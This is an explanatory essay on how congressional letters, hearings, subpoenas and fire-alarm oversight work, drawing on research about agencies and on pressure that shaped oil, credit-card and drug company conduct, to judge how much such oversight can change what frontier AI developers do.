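# How effective legislative inquiry and fire-alarm oversight are at shaping AI company behaviour

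## What are legislative inquiry and fire-alarm oversight, and what force does a lawmaker's letter have?

In a legislative inquiry, members or committees of a legislature try to get information from a company or a government agency. They may write a letter, ask for a briefing, hold a hearing or issue a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents). In fire-alarm oversight, lawmakers wait for outsiders or insiders to complain and then respond. The US Congress has investigated government departments since 1792, when a House committee looked into an army's defeat on the western frontier. Since 2023, lawmakers have used the same tools on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), including frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Much of what makes these tools work on government departments is missing with private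 companies.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes police-patrol oversight from fire-alarm oversight, and argues that scholars who had long complained that Congress neglected to watch the agencies it creates were looking only for the first kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the standard handbook for congressional staff, still uses the distinction and quotes the paper's definitions. In police-patrol oversight, Congress on its own initiative "examines a sample of executive-agency activities", hoping to find violations and to discourage them by being seen to look. Annual budget hearings are an example. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress first sets up "a system of rules, procedures, and informal practices" through which citizens and interest groups can examine an agency's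 decisions, accuse it of straying and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation*, gives several reasons why a legislator would prefer fire alarms to police patrols. Alarms save the time that patrols spend finding nothing. A complaint shows that some constituent cares about the problem, whereas a patrol may find problems that matter to no voter. Fixing a problem that someone has complained about also earns the legislator credit. Alarms probably secure better compliance too, because the sanctions fall on a known offender. On this view, a legislature that seems to neglect oversight may have chosen a less demanding form of it, and a small number of inspections does not prove that it has little control.

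It does not prove control either. Kamarck (2016), in *A Congressional Oversight Office*, argues that Congress has let routine monitoring wither because fire-alarm oversight gets the headlines. She cites a fall in oversight hearings, excluding those of the appropriations committees, from 782 in the first half of 1983 to 287 in the first half of 1997. Hearings are only part of oversight, though, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

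A preference for alarms can delay Congress's response to problems that routine, patrol-style oversight has already found. The Congressional Research Service offers the broad investigations of 2014 into veterans who died while waiting for hospital care as a model of fire-alarm oversight. Those investigations followed reports by CNN and an inspector general. But Kamarck notes that Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had reported serious scheduling problems at the same health service in March 2013.

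Another weakness is that the people who pull the alarm are parties to the dispute, so their reports are not necessarily credible, as Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. They also tend to hold more extreme preferences than the legislators who listen to them. In Bawn's summary, a legislator can reasonably believe such a source if speaking up requires a sacrifice, if the source would be penalised for lying, or if the source is known to want what the legislator wants. An employee who risks a career to report a danger meets the first condition, but a competitor who reports the same danger may meet none of them.

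### Why a company is not an agency

All of this theory concerns agencies. Congress is the principal, the party that wants a task done, and the agency is the agent that does it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* explains that Congress can create an agency, design its structure, list its powers and fund it. McCubbins calls the result "the big club behind the door", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Barry Weingast. Officials know that Congress can cut a programme's funding or end a career, so they adjust before Congress acts.

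Congress did not create OpenAI, does not choose its directors and does not vote on its budget. Most of the procedures that support fire-alarm oversight of agencies are also missing. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must give notice before it adopts a new policy, take comments, and tie its decision to the evidence. McCubbins counts these duties among the procedures that let constituents sound an alarm in time. The act does not bind companies, so it does not require a developer to consult anyone before rewriting its safety framework, the published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires.

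A lawmaker's leverage over a company therefore has to come from elsewhere. One source is publicity, since customers, investors and employees also read the letter. Lawmakers can also turn to other authorities. A member can ask the Government Accountability Office or an inspector general to look into a matter, and a committee can refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, but Congress cannot itself try or punish a company for wrongdoing.

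The remaining threat is a new law. The bargaining model in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* treats a hearing as a signal that takes effort to send, and that shows how likely a committee is to draft and pass a bill overruling an agency. This logic applies reasonably well to companies, since a committee that makes the effort to hold a hearing may be serious about a bill. But McCubbins also notes that such threats become weak when lawmakers disagree. A bill needs the approval of both chambers and normally the president, so an agency that pleases any one of them can keep its policy. A company has the same protection and, unlike an agency, doesn't depend on Congress for its annual funding.

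### From letter to contempt

The Congressional Research Service wrote its manual mainly about the executive branch but says the lessons generally apply to private companies too. Congress may investigate any subject on which it could legislate. The Supreme Court has denied it any power to "expose for the sake of exposure", but that limit does little to protect AI developers, because Congress could plainly legislate on the safety of AI models. Congress can take the following steps, listed in rising order of force.

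| Step | Who may use it | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight letter | Any member, alone or with others | No legal penalty; possible bad publicity |
| Staff briefing | Staff of any member or committee, if the company agrees | No legal penalty; a committee may escalate |
| Voluntary testimony | A committee, at a hearing it has called | No legal penalty; a committee may escalate |
| Sworn testimony | A committee, or its staff where they have authority to take depositions | No legal penalty for staying away unless there is a subpoena; prosecution for lying |
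| Subpoena | Committees and subcommittees; in most House committees, the chair alone | Risk of contempt proceedings |
| Contempt | In practice the full House or Senate, then prosecutors or a court | A fine and up to a year in jail, or a court order to comply |

The Congressional Research Service describes staff contacts and voluntary compliance as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations, and many voluntary requests succeed at least in part. That experience comes largely from requests to agencies, which have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Congress. The Supreme Court has been less hopeful, remarking that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing" and that the information people volunteer is not always accurate or complete.

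An oversight letter is a written request for answers or documents, and by itself it does not compel the company to respond. Its weight depends largely on who signs it. A committee chair can follow a letter with a subpoena, and the company's lawyers know that. A member without a committee's backing can publish the letter and any reply, or complain publicly if none comes.

An oath increases the legal risk of lying to a committee, but not of refusing to appear. Perjury requires a willful and material false statement made while a quorum of the committee is present, normally two members in the House and one in the Senate. Members do not have to attend depositions, which are private interviews under oath. The House elected in 2024 gave deposition authority to every standing committee except Rules. For a technical subject, a deposition may be more useful than a televised hearing, because committee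 lawyers could question an engineer who has the facts, whereas the witness at a hearing is often an executive who does not.

The subpoena is the first step that creates a legal duty to respond. In the Senate only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue one without the consent of the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Once a company receives a subpoena its defences are fairly thin:

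- The privilege against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, and a corporation cannot claim it.
- A law that forbids public disclosure of a document does not justify keeping it from Congress. A company that is willing to help but has promised confidentiality to someone else can ask for a "friendly subpoena", which gives it legal cover.
- Committees have long held that they may accept or reject a claim of attorney-client privilege as they see fit. A remark by the Supreme Court in 2020 put some doubt on that position without settling it.

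A company usually cannot ask a court to cancel a legislative subpoena in advance. To challenge it, the company has to refuse to comply, wait for enforcement and then argue its case.

A committee chair cannot hold a witness in contempt without the support of the full chamber. In 1971 the House rejected a committee's attempt to hold the president of CBS in contempt for refusing to hand over unbroadcast film. In a criminal case, the House or Senate certifies the refusal to the Justice Department, which decides for itself whether to prosecute. A conviction punishes the witness without necessarily producing the documents. A civil suit is a better way to get information, because a judge can order the witness to comply. The Senate has a statute for such suits. The House does not, and although it has sued successfully, its authority to do so may face further litigation. Each chamber also has an old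 power to arrest and hold a defiant witness, which neither appears to have used since the 1930s.

### Why the minority can only write

On 10 August 2026 House Democrats led by Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for public hearings on that summer's AI security incidents. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to answer questions under oath. *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) explained that the request went to a political opponent because members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. The Speaker and the Republican committee chairs control the calendar. The Democrats could write to OpenAI and Anthropic on their own authority, and they did so the same day, with numbered questions and a deadline that had no legal force.

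The minority's formal rights do not close this gap. A majority of a House committee's minority members can call their own witnesses, but only at a hearing the chair has decided to hold. An old statute lets seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from executive agencies, but not from companies, and since 2023 a House order has required the committee's chair to be one of the seven. Minority senators have more leverage. On most Senate committees, the chair needs the ranking member's agreement to issue a subpoena without a vote, and any senator can threaten to delay other business.

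### When a false answer to Congress is a crime

A company that replies to a letter is not under oath, so perjury law does not apply. But the federal false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie knowingly about something material, sworn or not, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both. In 1995, the Supreme Court's decision in *Hubbard v. United States* stopped prosecutors from using the statute for statements to Congress. The Justice Department's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* describes how Congress restored that power the following year. The statute still does not cover everything people tell lawmakers.

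Under the U.S. Congress' *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* (1996), the restored statute applies to the legislative branch in only two situations. The first is administrative business, such as payments and procurement, together with any document that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress. The second is an "investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", consistent with House or Senate rules.

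If the chair of a committee investigating a developer writes to it with questions, a knowingly false reply on a material point can be a crime, even though the company was free not to answer. *United States v. Bowser*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision, supports this. A congressional aide had certified to the Office of Congressional Ethics that he had handed over all the documents it asked for. That office cannot issue subpoenas, and cooperation with it is voluntary, but the court still upheld his convictions for false statements, as Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Rules Obstruction of Office of Congressional Ethics Not a Crime* (2020) reports. The court also affirmed the trial court's dismissal of a separate charge of obstructing Congress, because the obstruction statute protects only inquiries by a chamber or its committees.

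The false-statements law probably doesn't cover a false reply to a letter that members send on their own initiative. No committee has authorised the inquiry, and the law's phrase "office of the Congress" more naturally describes a body like the ethics office, which the House set up by resolution, than a member's personal office. A prosecutor could argue otherwise, and *Bowser* did not decide the point. Even so, a company runs much less legal risk in giving a false reply to a group of minority members, who have to rely on such letters, than in giving one to a committee chair.

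Even where the statute applies, it is a modest deterrent. Only the Justice Department can bring a case, and Holland & Knight's *Submitting a False Statement to Congress* calls prosecutions for lying to Congress rare. Of the prominent cases it describes, one ended in an acquittal and another in a conviction that was overturned. The statute also does little about evasion, because a boilerplate reply that restates published policy or general commitments without answering the question may contain nothing false.

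### What would count as success

An inquiry can produce three kinds of outcome, and it may succeed at one while failing at another. The first is information. A reply is informative if it gives a specific, checkable fact that was not already public, so even a ten-page letter may be uninformative. The second is conduct, meaning that the company does something it would not otherwise have done. The third is law, meaning an enacted statute rather than a bill or a promise of one. Achieving one outcome can make another less likely. If a company heads off a bill by changing a product, lawmakers get a change in conduct but no law, and they may learn nothing from the company.

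Disclosure of information is the easiest effect to credit to an inquiry, because one can compare the answer with the question and check whether the fact was already public. Changes in conduct and law are much harder to credit. Even for agencies, on which scholars have decades of data, *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* describes the debate over legislative control as unresolved. For companies, there are at least three obstacles to attributing such changes to an inquiry.

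Anticipation is the most awkward of them because it can hide success completely. McCubbins invokes a "law of anticipated reactions", under which officials who know the limits stay inside them and no sanction ever becomes visible. A developer may likewise drop a risky feature because its lawyers can imagine a hearing over it. Comparing the company's conduct before and after an actual letter would then show no change, even though oversight had worked. But an inquiry with no influence would leave the same record, so thin evidence is not a reason to assume anticipation. Showing it requires separate evidence, such as an internal document or a former employee's account of why the company acted.

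Pressures also tend to arrive together. A serious incident at an AI company can bring press coverage, worried customers, lawsuits and regulators' questions in the same fortnight as a letter from Congress. If the company then changes a policy, it is hard to tell from the order of events which of these caused the change. Better evidence of the letter's influence would be a change that matches a request only the lawmakers made, or one that came before the other pressures built up.

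Finally, lawmakers do not pick their targets at random. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe that committees and their chairs use oversight to present themselves well to interest groups and constituents, often by responding to alarms from groups unhappy with an agency. A company already in the news for a failure has its own reasons to fix the problem, and would probably make some improvement without a letter from Congress. To judge a letter's effect, it would help to compare its recipient with a company that had similar trouble but received no letter. There may be no such company, because there are few frontier developers and lawmakers tend to write to several at once.

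## When does legislative oversight change what government agencies do?

Government agencies are much easier to compare than frontier developers because there are dozens of agencies, they fail in similar ways year after year, and auditors record the failures. The evidence suggests that hearings change what agencies do, though modestly. Researchers know much less about what letters achieve.

### Do agencies repeat a failing after a hearing?

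*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2017) covers 14,431 "infractions" from 1991 to 2012, meaning criticisms of federal agencies that could plausibly have led to a hearing. More than four-fifths came from inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to agencies. The rest came from the Government Accountability Office's lists of management problems and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein sorted the infractions into 42 subjects and checked, for each one, whether Congress held a hearing on the same agency and subject within a year. He then checked whether the agency drew the same kind of criticism the following year.

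One of his examples shows why simply comparing the two groups would mislead. After failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress in 2000 ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting data on defects. The agency delayed, a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing in February 2002, and the first phase was ready within nine months. But legislators at that hearing also criticised the agency's delay over a rule on tyre-pressure warnings, which was still unfinished in 2004. Meanwhile, the agency began peer review of its recall decisions, as its inspector general had recommended, although no legislator had raised the matter. Peer review was easy for an office with eight analysts, while the warning rule imposed costs on carmakers and ended up in court.

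Feinstein therefore used an algorithm to pair each infraction that drew a hearing with one that did not. Both members of a pair concerned the same subject and fell in the same two-year Congress. They were also as close as possible on nine other characteristics, including the political distance between agency and committee, whether the agency was mainly a regulator, and how many critical editorials had appeared. Infractions without a hearing recurred 40.9% of the time and those with a hearing 33.3% of the time, a relative fall of about 18.5%. Congress held hearings on roughly 236 of these infractions a year, so a gap of that size would prevent about 18 repeats annually. (Feinstein's own total is 47, which is hard to square with the two rates.)

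The result is weaker for the 2,070 most politically contested infractions, such as complaints that an agency was too harsh or too lenient with an industry. The estimated fall for these was 14.6%, and the margin of error included zero. Arguments over how tightly to restrain AI developers look more like these cases than like the procurement and bookkeeping problems that make up much of the data.

Selection could bias the main estimate in either direction. Feinstein acknowledges that he could not measure how much an issue mattered to donors and interest groups, or whether it was a legislator's pet cause. Matching on subject also does little to capture how hard a particular problem was to fix. The estimate is too high if committees prefer problems that an agency can solve quickly, and too low if they prefer harder ones. The measure of recurrence is also rough, because it counts a new procurement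 failure as a repeat of an old one at the same agency and treats a problem as solved once the inspector general stops writing about it.

A committee can hold a hearing by itself, but only the full Congress can punish an agency that ignores it. Feinstein found that hearings were more common when a committee's views were close to those of its chamber, which is when a threat of legislation is most believable. His estimate therefore describes hearings that were often backed by a credible threat. Hearings held by a committee that could not win its chamber's support might achieve less.

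He leaves open why hearings work. Agencies may fear a new law, or senior officials may dislike public embarrassment. Junior officials may also tip off Congress about a problem, win promotion after the hearing and then fix the problem themselves. The reason matters for companies, because embarrassment would affect them much more readily than a threat that depends on Congress's power over agencies.

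### Twenty years of hearings on improper payments

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) has a narrower subject and a firmer measure, the rate of improper payments. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, such as a benefit paid to a fraudulent claimant. Agencies whose programmes are at risk of such payments estimate the rate by checking a sample of past payments. Both parties in Congress and successive presidents have wanted the rate to fall, so oversight ought to have a good chance of working.

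Ban and Hill matched these rates, for fiscal years 2000 to 2021, to hearings at which an agency's officials testified about improper payments. Their main model is:

*rate = agency's usual level + effect of the year + β × (hearing this year) + γ × (years since last hearing) + error*

The first two terms control for lasting differences between agencies and for changes that affect all agencies at once, such as a new statute. The estimate of γ, the yearly change in the rate after a hearing, is about −0.1 percentage points for agencies and −0.17 for individual programmes. The average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. At the agency-level pace, an agency would cut its rate by about half a percentage point in the five years after a hearing.

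Measured error rates tended to rise in the year of the hearing, so a researcher who checked after twelve months would have thought that oversight had backfired. Ban and Hill read the transcripts and concluded that officials were probably looking harder and finding errors they had previously missed. If so, the hearings produced information first and changed conduct only later.

The estimate depends on the method. When Ban and Hill looked for a single lasting drop instead of a gradual decline, they estimated a much larger effect of 1.5 points. When they used a newer technique that avoids comparing agencies with others that had already had hearings, the results were imprecise and showed no substantial effect. They also could not entirely rule out that committees had picked agencies because of their payment problems, although earlier changes in the rate did not predict which agencies would be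 called.

Stronger measures did no better. The average rate fell from about 5% to 3.75% between 2009 and 2013, after an executive order and a new statute, but later rose again. Directions to agencies in 75 reports from the House Appropriations Committee, which drafts their budgets, had no clear effect. In this case, Congress had easily obtained plenty of information about the size of the problem, but that did not lead to much change in agencies' conduct.

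The larger effect Feinstein found is compatible with this. An agency can get a late computer system off an inspector general's list with one repair, but improper payments arise from missing documents, old technology, fraud and applicants' mistakes, so no single repair ends them. Hearings seem to have the most effect when the agency knows what to fix and can fix it.

### When committees look, and what they ask for

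Committees may get results partly because they call agencies that are already willing to change. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, counted days of oversight hearings from 1947 to 2010. Scholars already knew that hearings increase when Congress and the president belong to different parties. MacDonald and McGrath found that they also increase in the first two years after a party that controls a chamber wins back the presidency. In those years a chamber held about 85 more hearing days a year than under settled one-party government, or about 28% more. The increase was larger when the party had been out of the presidency for longer. Their model predicts about 450 House hearing days a year after the other party has held the presidency for four years, and more than 625 after twelve.

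MacDonald and McGrath suggest that committees use these periods to undo what agencies decided under the previous president, when new appointees will cooperate. Separate data on 62 agencies from 1999 to 2011 fit that account, since in these periods committees held 9% more hearings with agencies that shared their ideology than with others. But MacDonald and McGrath had no direct evidence that any policy changed as a result. If they are right, some of the improvement after a hearing might have happened anyway, because the agency's new leaders wanted it. This cannot fully explain Feinstein's result, because he found that repeated failings fell under every combination of president and House majority in his period, by 7.3% to 22.9%, although two of the estimates were not statistically significant.

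Committees also do much of their oversight outside hearings. Selin and Grace Moore examined the two committees with the broadest oversight duties, one in each chamber, from 1999 to 2021. The committees held 3,061 oversight hearings and issued 744 investigative reports, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent them 6,248 documents. Only 309 of the reports, about 42%, were connected to a hearing. Staff from both parties jointly produced about 39% of the reports, which is more cooperation than one would expect from televised hearings. The committees relied less on the GAO over time. The House committee's chair received an average of 271 GAO documents a year around 2000 and 87 by the end of the period.

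These numbers measure effort and don't show whether anyone acted on it. Selin and Moore reviewed earlier research and found little evidence that legislative scrutiny makes agencies more responsive or prompts change in the private sector, and some evidence that it encourages officials to give ambiguous, biased or inaccurate information. One committee staff director told them that "80% of hearings are about the narrative." Committees do most of their fact-finding before the hearing, through document requests and staff interviews, and by the time it takes place they have usually decided what they want to show.

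### What a member's letter gets from an agency

Most contact between Congress and agencies takes place without a hearing or a report. Lowande (2018), in *Who Polices the Administrative State?*, obtained the correspondence logs of 16 agencies and found that individual legislators do most of the oversight by writing to agencies privately. He tested whether members write more to agencies they disagree with by using the change from President Bush to President Obama, which shifted the agencies' politics while many legislators stayed in office. Disagreement had little effect, and members wrote because they sat on a relevant committee or because something affected their district.

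An agency's response to a legislator's letter depends partly on who signs it. In *Politicization and Responsiveness in Executive Agencies*, Lowande analysed more than 24,000 requests from legislators to 13 agencies between 2007 and 2014. Agencies systematically prioritised policy requests from members of the majority party. When presidents appointed more political staff to an agency, it favoured members of the president's party instead and became less responsive overall. An oversight letter from the minority party is therefore at a disadvantage even with agencies, which have strong reasons to keep Congress content.

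A quick answer may still be boilerplate, and quality is difficult to judge across thousands of letters on different subjects. In an unusual case in January 2011, Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, sent 107 agencies identical questions about how they handled requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. Because the questions were identical, researchers working with the committee's staff could compare how long each agency took and how the committee rated its answer, as *The United States Congress, Responsiveness, and Administrative Agency Performance* describes. Wood and Lewis (2017), in *Agency Performance Challenges and Agency Politicization*, compared requests from a congressional committee with requests for the same information that researchers made at about the same time. They found modest evidence that more politicised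 agencies responded less well.

Replies also depend on agencies having staff to write them. Project On Government Oversight's *Congressional Letters to Agencies Going Unanswered* linked agencies' failure to reply under President Trump to vacancies in the offices that handle relations with Congress. The Labor Department's website had once listed almost two dozen political appointees in its office but no longer listed any.

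None of this research measures whether a letter changed what an agency did. Ban and Hill hoped to test letters alongside hearings, but only 80 of the 34,419 contacts between legislators and 11 agencies in fiscal years 2005 to 2014 concerned payment problems. Members rarely write about a technical failing that no constituent has noticed. Letters are therefore the tool with the least evidence about their effect on agencies, although lawmakers use them more than any other tool on AI companies.

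### When a legislator can learn from an alarm

A legislator has to decide whether to believe a complaint before acting on it. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models that decision. In the model, an agency proposes a new policy, and the legislature must accept it or keep the existing one. Each policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone prefers the policy closer to their own ideal point. The legislature may not know where the proposal falls on the line, but an informed party does, and can report it truthfully or lie. The legislature can also spend resources to find out for itself, which is police-patrol oversight.

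Lupia and McCubbins define learning as a change in belief according to Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that a programme is dangerous. If an informant would complain whether or not there was a danger, she learns nothing from the complaint and her estimate should stay at 20%. If the informant always complains when there is a danger but only 10% of the time when there is none, the probability of danger after a complaint is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%. How much she learns depends on how likely the informant would be to complain if nothing were wrong, so she needs to know something about the informant's motives.

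Bawn's three grounds for believing a source (a sacrifice, a penalty for lying and a shared aim) all apply here, and the model makes two of them more precise. The legislature can believe even an opponent's report if the penalty for lying is greater than the gain from a successful deception. A sacrifice can also be informative when the agency itself makes it. An agency that spent money and effort on a proposal presumably expects a real gain from it, so the legislature can rule out a trivial change. The legislature can also learn the truth by checking for itself, if it has the resources.

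When none of these conditions holds, a legislature still has the legal power to reward and punish but cannot tell which to do, so delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Lupia and McCubbins thought Congress could usually avoid this with agencies because it can design the rules under which people report to it.

In their model, the agency's own account counts as an alarm, as do complaints from outsiders. The agency knows the most but also has the strongest reason to withhold information. An AI company replying to a lawmaker's letter is in the same position. Lawmakers can treat its assurances as evidence only if a false one would harm the company, or if they have another way to check.

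### Why each legislator leaves the work to others

Even a legislator who could learn a lot from an inquiry may leave the investigating to someone else. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, modelled two legislators who want the same thing from an agency but cannot tell how much of its spending is avoidable. Either can pay for an inquiry that may reveal the answer, and both see the result.

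A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose each of two legislators gains *B* from learning the truth, an inquiry has probability *π* of finding it, and whoever conducts the inquiry gives up *C*. The inquiry is worth 2*πB* to the pair, but a legislator deciding whether to conduct it compares only their own *πB* with *C*. If *π* is one half, *B* is 10 and *C* is 6, the inquiry is worth 10 to the pair, but neither legislator conducts it because whoever did so would give up 6 to gain 5.

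When the cost drops to 4, one legislator will investigate. A second inquiry would add *π*(1 − *π*)*B*, or 2.5, to each legislator's expected gain. The combined gain of 5 exceeds the cost, but the second legislator stays out because their own gain is only 2.5. Gailmard shows that a better method of inquiry can leave the pair worse off, because it may tempt one of them to stop investigating and rely on the other. The problem affects both police patrols and fire alarms, and it arises even though the legislators agree on everything.

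Publicity works against effective oversight to some extent. In the model, a legislator who investigates also gets a benefit that others cannot share, such as favourable news coverage, whatever the inquiry finds. Lawmakers therefore have more reason to send a letter that makes news than to spend months on the documents that come back. Wohlstetter (1989), in *The Politics Of Legislative Oversight*, found a similar pattern in six American states monitoring school reforms. Legislators there chose forms of oversight that took little time and brought political benefits, and often treated controlling how the reforms worked as secondary.

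Scholars disagree about whether several committees should oversee the same subject. Feinstein wants overlapping jurisdictions, so that one unrepresentative committee cannot block scrutiny of a problem that the rest of Congress cares about. Gailmard's model implies that overlap encourages each committee to wait for the others. Both can be right, since Feinstein is worried about a committee that does not want to investigate, and Gailmard about committees that would rather leave the work to others. Overlap can also give agencies an excuse for slow answers. When the House Judiciary Committee complained about delays at the Department of Homeland Security, the department's secretary conceded that nearly a year was too long, but pointed out that well over 100 committees and subcommittees were sending questions (Selin 2013). An AI company that receives overlapping letters from several groups of members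 can make the same excuse.

### What is missing when the target is a company

The agencies in these studies deal with Congress regularly. In Ban and Hill's data, all but one of them had a witness testify before Congress on some subject every year. A former committee staff director told MacDonald and McGrath about a nurse who had reported that a drug built up to toxic levels in patients with impaired kidneys, which its label did not mention. The Food and Drug Administration resisted at first and then changed the label, partly, the director thought, because it feared the committee's other investigations. Frontier AI developers do not routinely return to the same committee in this way, and a company that disappoints lawmakers this year may not need anything from them next year.

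Legislatures do not control AI companies' budgets, though this may matter less than it seems. The appropriations reports on improper payments had no clear effect, and Gailmard stresses that committees also influence officials through praise and embarrassment. Officials fear embarrassment because it makes their subordinates harder to manage and damages their dealings with other agencies and interest groups. A public rebuke can also hurt a company, but research on agencies cannot show whether it hurts enough to make the company change a product that earns money.

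A committee overseeing an agency can usually compare the agency's conduct with a statute. The road-safety agency had a legal duty to build its defect system, so the subcommittee could point to a specific failure. Committees with jurisdiction over AI also exist, and a House oversight subcommittee was already holding hearings on it in 2023. But where no law sets a standard for an AI developer, lawmakers can hold the company only to its own promises. Selin and Moore observe that hearings about private industry often reveal that the executive branch has no legal authority to act.

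The largest gap between oversight of agencies and oversight of AI companies is in follow-up. An inspector general returned to the road-safety agency in 2004 and recorded which problems it had fixed. Agencies must publish improper payment rates whether or not anyone in Congress asks that year. These routine checks put pressure on officials and allow researchers to estimate the effect of a hearing. AI companies have no inspector general, so unless an outside body with access checks later, a company can promise a change at a hearing and nobody in Congress will know whether it happened.

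Regulators can back up a congressional inquiry with powers that Congress lacks. A second staff member told MacDonald and McGrath about hearings on "cramming", in which phone companies added other firms' charges to customers' bills without consent. The companies at first denied knowing about it, but in the staffer's view the hearings proved that they were complicit. Three federal agencies then investigated, which led to hundreds of millions of dollars in fines, as well as refunds for customers. The committee's majority could not get the law it wanted against the practice, but the companies agreed to stop. The staffer credits the committee, which may well have prompted the investigations. But the agencies could investigate and penalise the companies in ways the committee could not, and one insider's account is not enough to separate the effect of the hearings from that of the fines.

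## Does political pressure without a new law change what companies do?

Companies sometimes change what they do under pressure from lawmakers before any law passes. Oil companies, banks and drug makers have held down prices while the US government was threatening to regulate them. The evidence is strongest for prices the public could see. The prices buyers actually paid for drugs moved much less. Companies under scrutiny have also adjusted their accounts and bought more advertising, which may ease the pressure without changing the conduct that caused it.

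### When a concession is worth its cost

Economists treat a legislative threat, the prospect of a new law, as a gamble. In the version that Stango (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market*, sets out, a company's value is an average of what it would be worth with the law and without it, weighted by the probability of each. It follows that a concession pays when:

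*(p − q) × L > C*

Here *p* is the probability of the law if the company does nothing, *q* is the probability if it concedes, *L* is the loss the law would cause and *C* is the cost of the concession. Suppose a law would cost a company $2 billion, and a concession would cut the law's probability from 10% to 6%. The concession is then worth up to 4% of $2 billion, or $80 million. The company should concede if the concession costs $50 million and refuse if it costs $100 million, even though the law would cost twenty times as much.

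The threat of regulation influences companies only to the extent that a concession would make regulation less likely, so even a serious threat may not change their conduct. Stango points out that if the chance of regulation does not depend on what companies do, the threat reduces their value but gives them no reason to change. A senator who wants to restrict AI developers whatever they do therefore has less influence over their conduct than one who would drop a bill in return for a specific change. Companies have equally little reason to concede when a law is certain to pass. Stango cites a model by the economists Amihai Glazer and Henry McMillan in which firms may even raise prices if regulation becomes more likely while their influence over it shrinks.

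A second difficulty is that a law usually covers a whole industry. If five companies would share the $2 billion loss equally, each would gain only $16 million from the fall in probability. No company would pay $50 million alone for that gain, although the five together would be $30 million better off after the expense. Gailmard's legislators faced the same problem when each left the investigating to the other. Companies can solve it by agreeing to concede together, but antitrust law may prevent this.

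### Oil, credit cards and drugs

Prices rise and fall for many reasons, so a slowdown in price rises during a political dispute is weak evidence that political pressure caused it. Researchers have therefore compared companies, expecting those with more to fear, or more influence over the threat, to limit their price rises more.

Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, applied this idea to the 1979 oil crisis by comparing the prices of major American oil companies with those of less visible competitors. They used the amount of television coverage of the crisis to measure political pressure. When coverage was heavy, the major companies held down the price of home heating oil, but not the price of residual fuel oil, which electric utilities bought and few voters noticed. Because the same companies sold both fuels, their general costs can't easily explain the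 difference. However, television coverage may be an unreliable measure of political pressure, since a jump in prices can itself attract coverage.

The threat to credit card companies arrived more suddenly. On 11 November 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he would like card interest rates to fall. Within two days the Senate had voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. Lobbying by banks and a retraction from the White House soon made it unlikely that the House would agree. But many members of Congress supported proposals to study the market and return to the question after 12 or 18 months. Issuers therefore had reason to think their next decisions would affect the chance of a cap.

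Stango found that in the first year average rates fell by about half a percentage point more than past patterns predicted, and by more than two points within four years. He also compared the 20 largest issuers, which members of Congress complained about, with smaller ones in a sample of nearly 200. In 1992 the large issuers cut their rates by 0.5 to 1.3 points more than the others, depending on the method, and three of his four estimates were statistically significant.

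Share prices provided a separate test. The large issuers' shares lost 10.6% in the eleven trading days after Bush's remark, while the market lost 3.9%. When one of these issuers later announced a rate cut while the threat remained, its shares gained about 11% relative to the market over the next five days. Its rivals gained 4% to 5%, although a competitor's rate cut did not normally raise their share prices. Investors seem to have thought that one bank's concession protected the whole industry. But this result depends on only three announcements, and Stango reports that the gains become smaller and less significant if he adds a fourth, made the day after the threat ended by his dating.

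Drug makers faced a longer campaign. In early 1993 President Clinton's health care task force was reportedly considering price controls. Drug companies' shares lost more than 40% relative to the market over the year in which the task force and the White House drew up the health care plan. Merck had promised in 1990 to keep its price rises at or below inflation, but no other major company followed at the time. By March 1993 nine companies, including Merck, had made the promise, and twelve more joined them during the year. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for an antitrust exemption so that it could enforce the promise through independent audits, but the department refused on 1 October.

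The companies appear to have coordinated anyway. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) tracked the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs from 1989 to 1996. Of the 162 price changes in the six months to October 1993, 82 were between 4.15% and 4.25%. No other half-year had so many companies settling on one figure. Companies that sold more of their drugs to the elderly were more likely to choose it. This fits the theory, because the government could easily control those prices through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The link was only weakly significant, but a year earlier these companies had been more likely to raise prices by more than 4.2%.

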